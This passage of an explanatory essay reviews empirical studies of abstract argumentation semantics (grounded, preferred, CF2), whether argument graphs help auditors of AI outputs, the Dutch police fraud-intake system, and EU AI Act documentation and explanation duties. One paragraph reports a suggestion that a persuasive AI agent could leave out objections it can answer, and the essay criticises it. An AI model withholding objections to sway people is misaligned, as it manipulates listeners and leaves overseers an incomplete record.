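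A second experiment, with 47 people, compared grounded and preferred semantics. One group saw a single reply to the objection. The other saw two replies that contradicted each other, for example that Cody is not a bird because he is a rabbit, and that he is not a bird because he is a cat. In the second case, the grounded extension is empty, but the original argument belongs to both preferred extensions. Confidence recovered about equally in the two groups, which Rahwan and colleagues count in favor of preferred semantics. With so few people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

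### Larger graphs

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg, who marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of three to five, and then gave a final individual answer, which was the only one counted. The discussion was meant to encourage careful reasoning, so the results may overstate how well a reader reasons alone.

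Sixty of the students judged a dispute with two contradictory replies. When the arguments cited scientific publications, the students' judgments of the original argument and the objection matched preferred semantics every time. When the arguments concerned a calculation tool, 97.5% matched. With news reports, 67.5% matched, and 27.5% matched grounded semantics instead. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that what students already knew about the world affected their answers, since the news item claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

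Another 25 students judged a dispute in which three replies attack the objection and also attack one another in a circle, like the witnesses who accuse each other of lying. Grounded and preferred semantics both leave every argument undecided. A less common rule, CF2, evaluates each group of arguments linked by cycles separately and picks a largest conflict-free set from it, even if that set can't defend itself. Each CF2 extension therefore contains one reply, which defeats the objection, so the original argument is in every extension.

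CF2 correctly predicted 56% of the students' judgments of the original argument and the objection. Grounded and preferred semantics predicted 12%, and none of the three predicted the remaining 32%. In the circle of witnesses, many people apparently reason that at least one witness must be telling the truth, and that an objection every witness contradicts must therefore fail.

The next experiment, reported in Cramer and Guillaume (2019), *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tried to keep outside knowledge from interfering. Its 61 students were looking for treasure on an imaginary island, where some islanders said that others were not trustworthy. There were twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each, and the students saw the arrows as well as the text. The percentages of judgments that each semantics predicted correctly were:

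| | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 students | 75.0 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| The 49 most coherent students | 82.8 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| 27 of those 49, who sometimes departed from grounded semantics | 73.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

A judgment counted as coherent if it followed rules that all the tested semantics share, such as rejecting an argument when one of its attackers is accepted.

Grounded semantics did much better here than in 2018, perhaps because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever an argument looked difficult would agree with it most of the time, and Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 of the coherent students did roughly this because the task was hard. The selection of students in the last row of the table lowers the score for grounded semantics, since that row includes only students who gave at least one coherent answer that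 grounded semantics did not predict.

In an earlier experiment, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*) also found that people who read arguments written in plain English agreed with the formal result in most cases.

Matching readers' intuitions does not make CF2 the right choice for an audit. Cramer and Guillaume point out that in ASPIC+ it violates closure, the requirement that an accepted set include whatever follows from it by strict rules. Using CF2 could therefore bring back the inconsistent conclusions that Caminada and Amgoud's postulates rule out. A better remedy is to state in the record which semantics the system used and explain any undecided status likely to surprise readers.

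### Whether people see the same attacks

These experiments test a semantics only if participants have the intended graph in mind. Before their 2018 experiment, Cramer and Guillaume checked this with 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation, using arguments from the Dubai study as well as their own. Rahwan and colleagues had intended most of their attacks to run in one direction. Only 17% of the students' answers and 44% of the experts' answers matched this, and most participants thought the two arguments attacked each other.

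That reading is reasonable, because if one person says that Alex's car battery is not working and another says that it is, each contradicts the other. When the attacks run both ways, the first argument no longer belongs to every preferred extension, so the theory would predict incomplete confidence in it. The people in Dubai may have followed the semantics quite well but applied it to a different graph.

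Careful wording can reduce the problem. Cramer and Guillaume kept four sets of arguments for their main experiment; the students had read these as intended 77% of the time and the experts 87%. In the later island scenario, every attack is a statement that someone is not trustworthy, because earlier tests suggested that people see this as a one-way attack. In *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume et al., 2022), participants also drew the attacks, and their drawings generally agreed with the theory. AI outputs aren't prepared this way, and neither are parliamentary debates, in which even the experts on EU politics often disagreed about attacks.

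Polberg and Hunter (2018) asked people to identify the attacks and supports in two written dialogues where speakers try to persuade each other, for instance about flu shots for hospital staff. They concluded that an argument graph needs arrows for support as well as attack, but described the experiment as exploratory and its results as only indicative.

Prakken, in *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, objects that this conclusion overlooks that support can also be part of an argument's structure, where premises support a conclusion, as in ASPIC+. Some items in the dialogues were bare claims, and others were complete arguments, such as one that hospital staff should get flu shots because their work often exposes them to the virus. Participants weren't asked to separate support between arguments from support inside them, so the experiment can't show which representation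 people find more natural.

For an auditor, a mismatch over attacks probably matters more than one over semantics. One line is enough to state a system's semantics, but readers who see a two-way conflict where the graph has a single arrow may conclude that the system made a mistake, or may not notice the difference. A short explanation next to each arrow would at least give them reasoning they could dispute.

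### How far such data can validate a theory

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first Dubai experiment online with many more people. In the 103 complete responses, the average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply. The drop was smaller than the original 0.7 points but still statistically significant.

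They also tested Rahwan and colleagues' suggestion that the effect occurs because hearing one objection makes people think of others. If so, showing all three arguments at once might remove the effect. A second group saw them this way and gave an average rating of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. A third group first read general rules, such as that a car will halt if its battery is not working, and so knew in advance how someone might object. This group gave higher ratings both before and after the objection and reply, but its ratings fell by a similar amount. The explanation therefore looks doubtful, although the second task may have been harder, since 26% of that group did not finish.

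Designers of gradual semantics have cited the Dubai results in support of void precedence, the principle that an argument with no attackers is more acceptable than one with attackers, even if other arguments defeat those attackers. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reply that the experiments compare an argument only with itself, before and after an objection, so they don't show that a weak argument nobody has challenged is better than a different argument that has survived a challenge. Void precedence is also awkward for an audit, since an argument could score higher simply because nobody had examined it.

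A more basic difficulty is that a semantics is meant to specify how people should reason. People are poor at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody takes this as a refutation of probability theory. Prakken therefore accepts experiments as only a partial test. They can show whether a theory uses concepts that people find natural, and a theory that fails this test may be useless to them even if it is correct. To argue that an abstract theory is correct, he would instead derive it from more detailed theories of reasoning that researchers have already examined, as Dung did with Pollock's system and others.

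This seems right for an audit, where agreement with the reader isn't the goal. Based on their results, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent meant to persuade people may do better by not raising an objection, even one it can answer, because the answer restores only part of the listener's confidence. An agent that followed this advice would be more persuasive but would leave a worse record, because an auditor needs to see the objections that failed.

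### Whether a graph helps a reader find an error

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the arguments and asked people which to accept. None of the researchers gave readers an AI answer containing a known mistake and measured how many found it with and without an argument graph, so the results don't show whether a graph helps with an audit.

The 2019 experiment comes closest to showing that people can use an argument graph. When shown the arrows, the students gave coherent answers 86.7% of the time, so most could follow a graph of up to eight arguments by hand. But a solver can do this perfectly. The students also had no reason to doubt the arrows, which the researchers had drawn correctly, whereas in a graph of AI outputs the arrows are where errors are most likely.

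In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic found that people who saw a graph followed the principles of gradual semantics more closely. They tested four principles, including void precedence. Following a principle more closely is an improvement only if the principle is sound and the graph is right. If the labeller has missed the attack of (d) on c′, a reader who follows the arrows will accept 1937 with more confidence than someone who read only the outputs.

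Ratings of clarity or justification also don't show whether people can find errors. Raters in the *ArgRE* study preferred requirements that came with a graph and traces, but nobody tested whether they could spot a bad requirement. Freedman and colleagues proved which way a verdict moves when a user changes an argument's score in ArgLLM, which helps a user who has already found the argument that needs changing. Carro and colleagues did measure accuracy, and people got better at telling true statements from false ones after reading a debate between two models. However, they read a transcript with no computed statuses for the arguments.

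A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a set of disputes with known answers and plant different errors in them, such as a false premise, a missing arrow and a reversed arrow. Each reader would get the answer alone, with a written explanation, or with a graph. The researchers would then compare how many errors each group found, how many sound steps it wrongly challenged, and how long it took. Missing arrows would be the most important case, because readers can't inspect them and have to think of them unprompted. A graph could well help readers find false premises but make missing arrows harder to notice.

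### The Dutch police system for online trade fraud

The best-known practical use of structured argumentation has avoided most of these problems by not using learned models to determine which arguments attack which. The Dutch police use such a system to process reports of online trade fraud, such as when a buyer pays and receives nothing. A parcel can go missing without a crime, so the system must decide whether a report probably describes fraud. People wrote its rules by hand, and the buyer's answers supply the premises.

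An invented and much simplified set of rules shows how this works:

1. If the buyer paid and the goods did not arrive, it is probably fraud.
2. If the seller has offered a refund, rule 1 does not apply.
3. If the seller gave a false name, rule 2 does not apply.

Suppose the buyer reports having paid and received nothing. The argument for fraud is now acceptable, but a refund offer could change that, so the system asks whether the seller made one. If the seller didn't, the system can stop, because a false name matters only if there was a refund offer. If the seller did, the argument from rule 2 undercuts the argument from rule 1, and the system has to ask about the name. A false name would undercut the argument from rule 2 and reinstate the argument for fraud. If the buyer never paid, one question is enough, because no further answer could lead to a conclusion of fraud under these rules.

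This is the stability check described earlier, and it spares people questions that can't affect the outcome. The published algorithm never wrongly reports stability, but when it misses a stable conclusion, the buyer has to answer an unnecessary question.

That guarantee doesn't establish how often the system's conclusions about fraud are correct, because a stable conclusion can still be wrong if a rule is wrong or the buyer is mistaken. Measuring accuracy would require following reports to the end of an investigation, including some that the system classified as not fraud.

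The attacks are more trustworthy than a learned labeller's because they follow from the rules. Rule 2 undercuts rule 1 in every report that mentions a refund, however the buyer words the rest, and adding a new fact never changes the attacks between existing arguments. An expert can read all the rules before anyone uses the system. If rule 2 is too generous to dishonest sellers, one correction applies to every later report. A language model that judges pairs of texts has no such list to inspect, so an auditor who finds one wrong attack can't tell how many others share its cause.

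The rules can still be incomplete, for instance when a new type of fraud appears. The facts given to the system can also be wrong. If buyers describe what happened in their own words, a program has to decide whether "he said he'd sort it out" is an offer of a refund. This is an easier form of the extraction problem, because the program only has to recognize facts from a fixed list. A buyer can confirm or correct each fact before the system uses it.

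The same fixed list makes the stability check meaningful, since it covers every question that could still come up. No such list exists when AI models give conflicting answers on an open topic. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the possibility that a newspaper item about a bridge might describe the start of construction. The police system is therefore good evidence that argumentation works in a narrow field with rules that experts can agree on, but much weaker evidence that it works with graphs that a model builds from arbitrary text.

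### What the EU AI Act requires

A company might hope that an argument record would also satisfy the law. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its main documentation duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices. Four articles are relevant:

| Article | Duty | What an argument graph could contribute |
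|---|---|---|
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation of the system | Little, since a graph covers one answer |
| 12 | The system automatically logs events | Part of a log entry |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output | Possibly a lot, if they can read the graph |
| 86 | Affected people can get an explanation of a decision | Some of the reasons for the decision |

The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. None of the four articles requires an argument graph.

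Article 11 requires documentation of the system as a whole. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it still requires this documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information to assess that compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may now use a simplified form. A provider could describe its semantics, its attack labeller and its tests in this documentation, but graphs from individual cases would not replace it.

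According to the summary in INNOQ's *Article Browser*, Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to trace the system's operation over its lifetime. A stored graph with its prompts and model versions would help. But the logs must also record events that point to risks, and some of these, such as a labeller that stops responding halfway through a case, never appear in a graph.

Article 13 is the closest match because it concerns whether deployers can interpret the system's output. The readers who saw two-way attacks in the Dubai arguments showed that a graph is not automatically interpretable, so a provider that relies on one would be wise to test it with the people who will use it.

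As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that these include decisions in which a human took part.

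An argument graph could supply the main elements if the deployer based the decision on it. It is a poor account of the AI system's role if a model produced the arguments after the decision, or if something outside the graph influenced which arguments the model generated. In the earlier loan example, a graph about the applicant's income would look like a clear explanation but omit the effect of the address.

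It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives no separate date for it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading, a bank that uses an existing credit-scoring system may not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Courts may read the provisions differently, and other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, may still give credit applicants a right to an explanation.

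Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design never changes. Whether this deadline applies to the police intake system depends on whether it counts as high-risk. Its hand-written rules don't necessarily put it outside the Act, since the amended version lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" as a category of AI technology.
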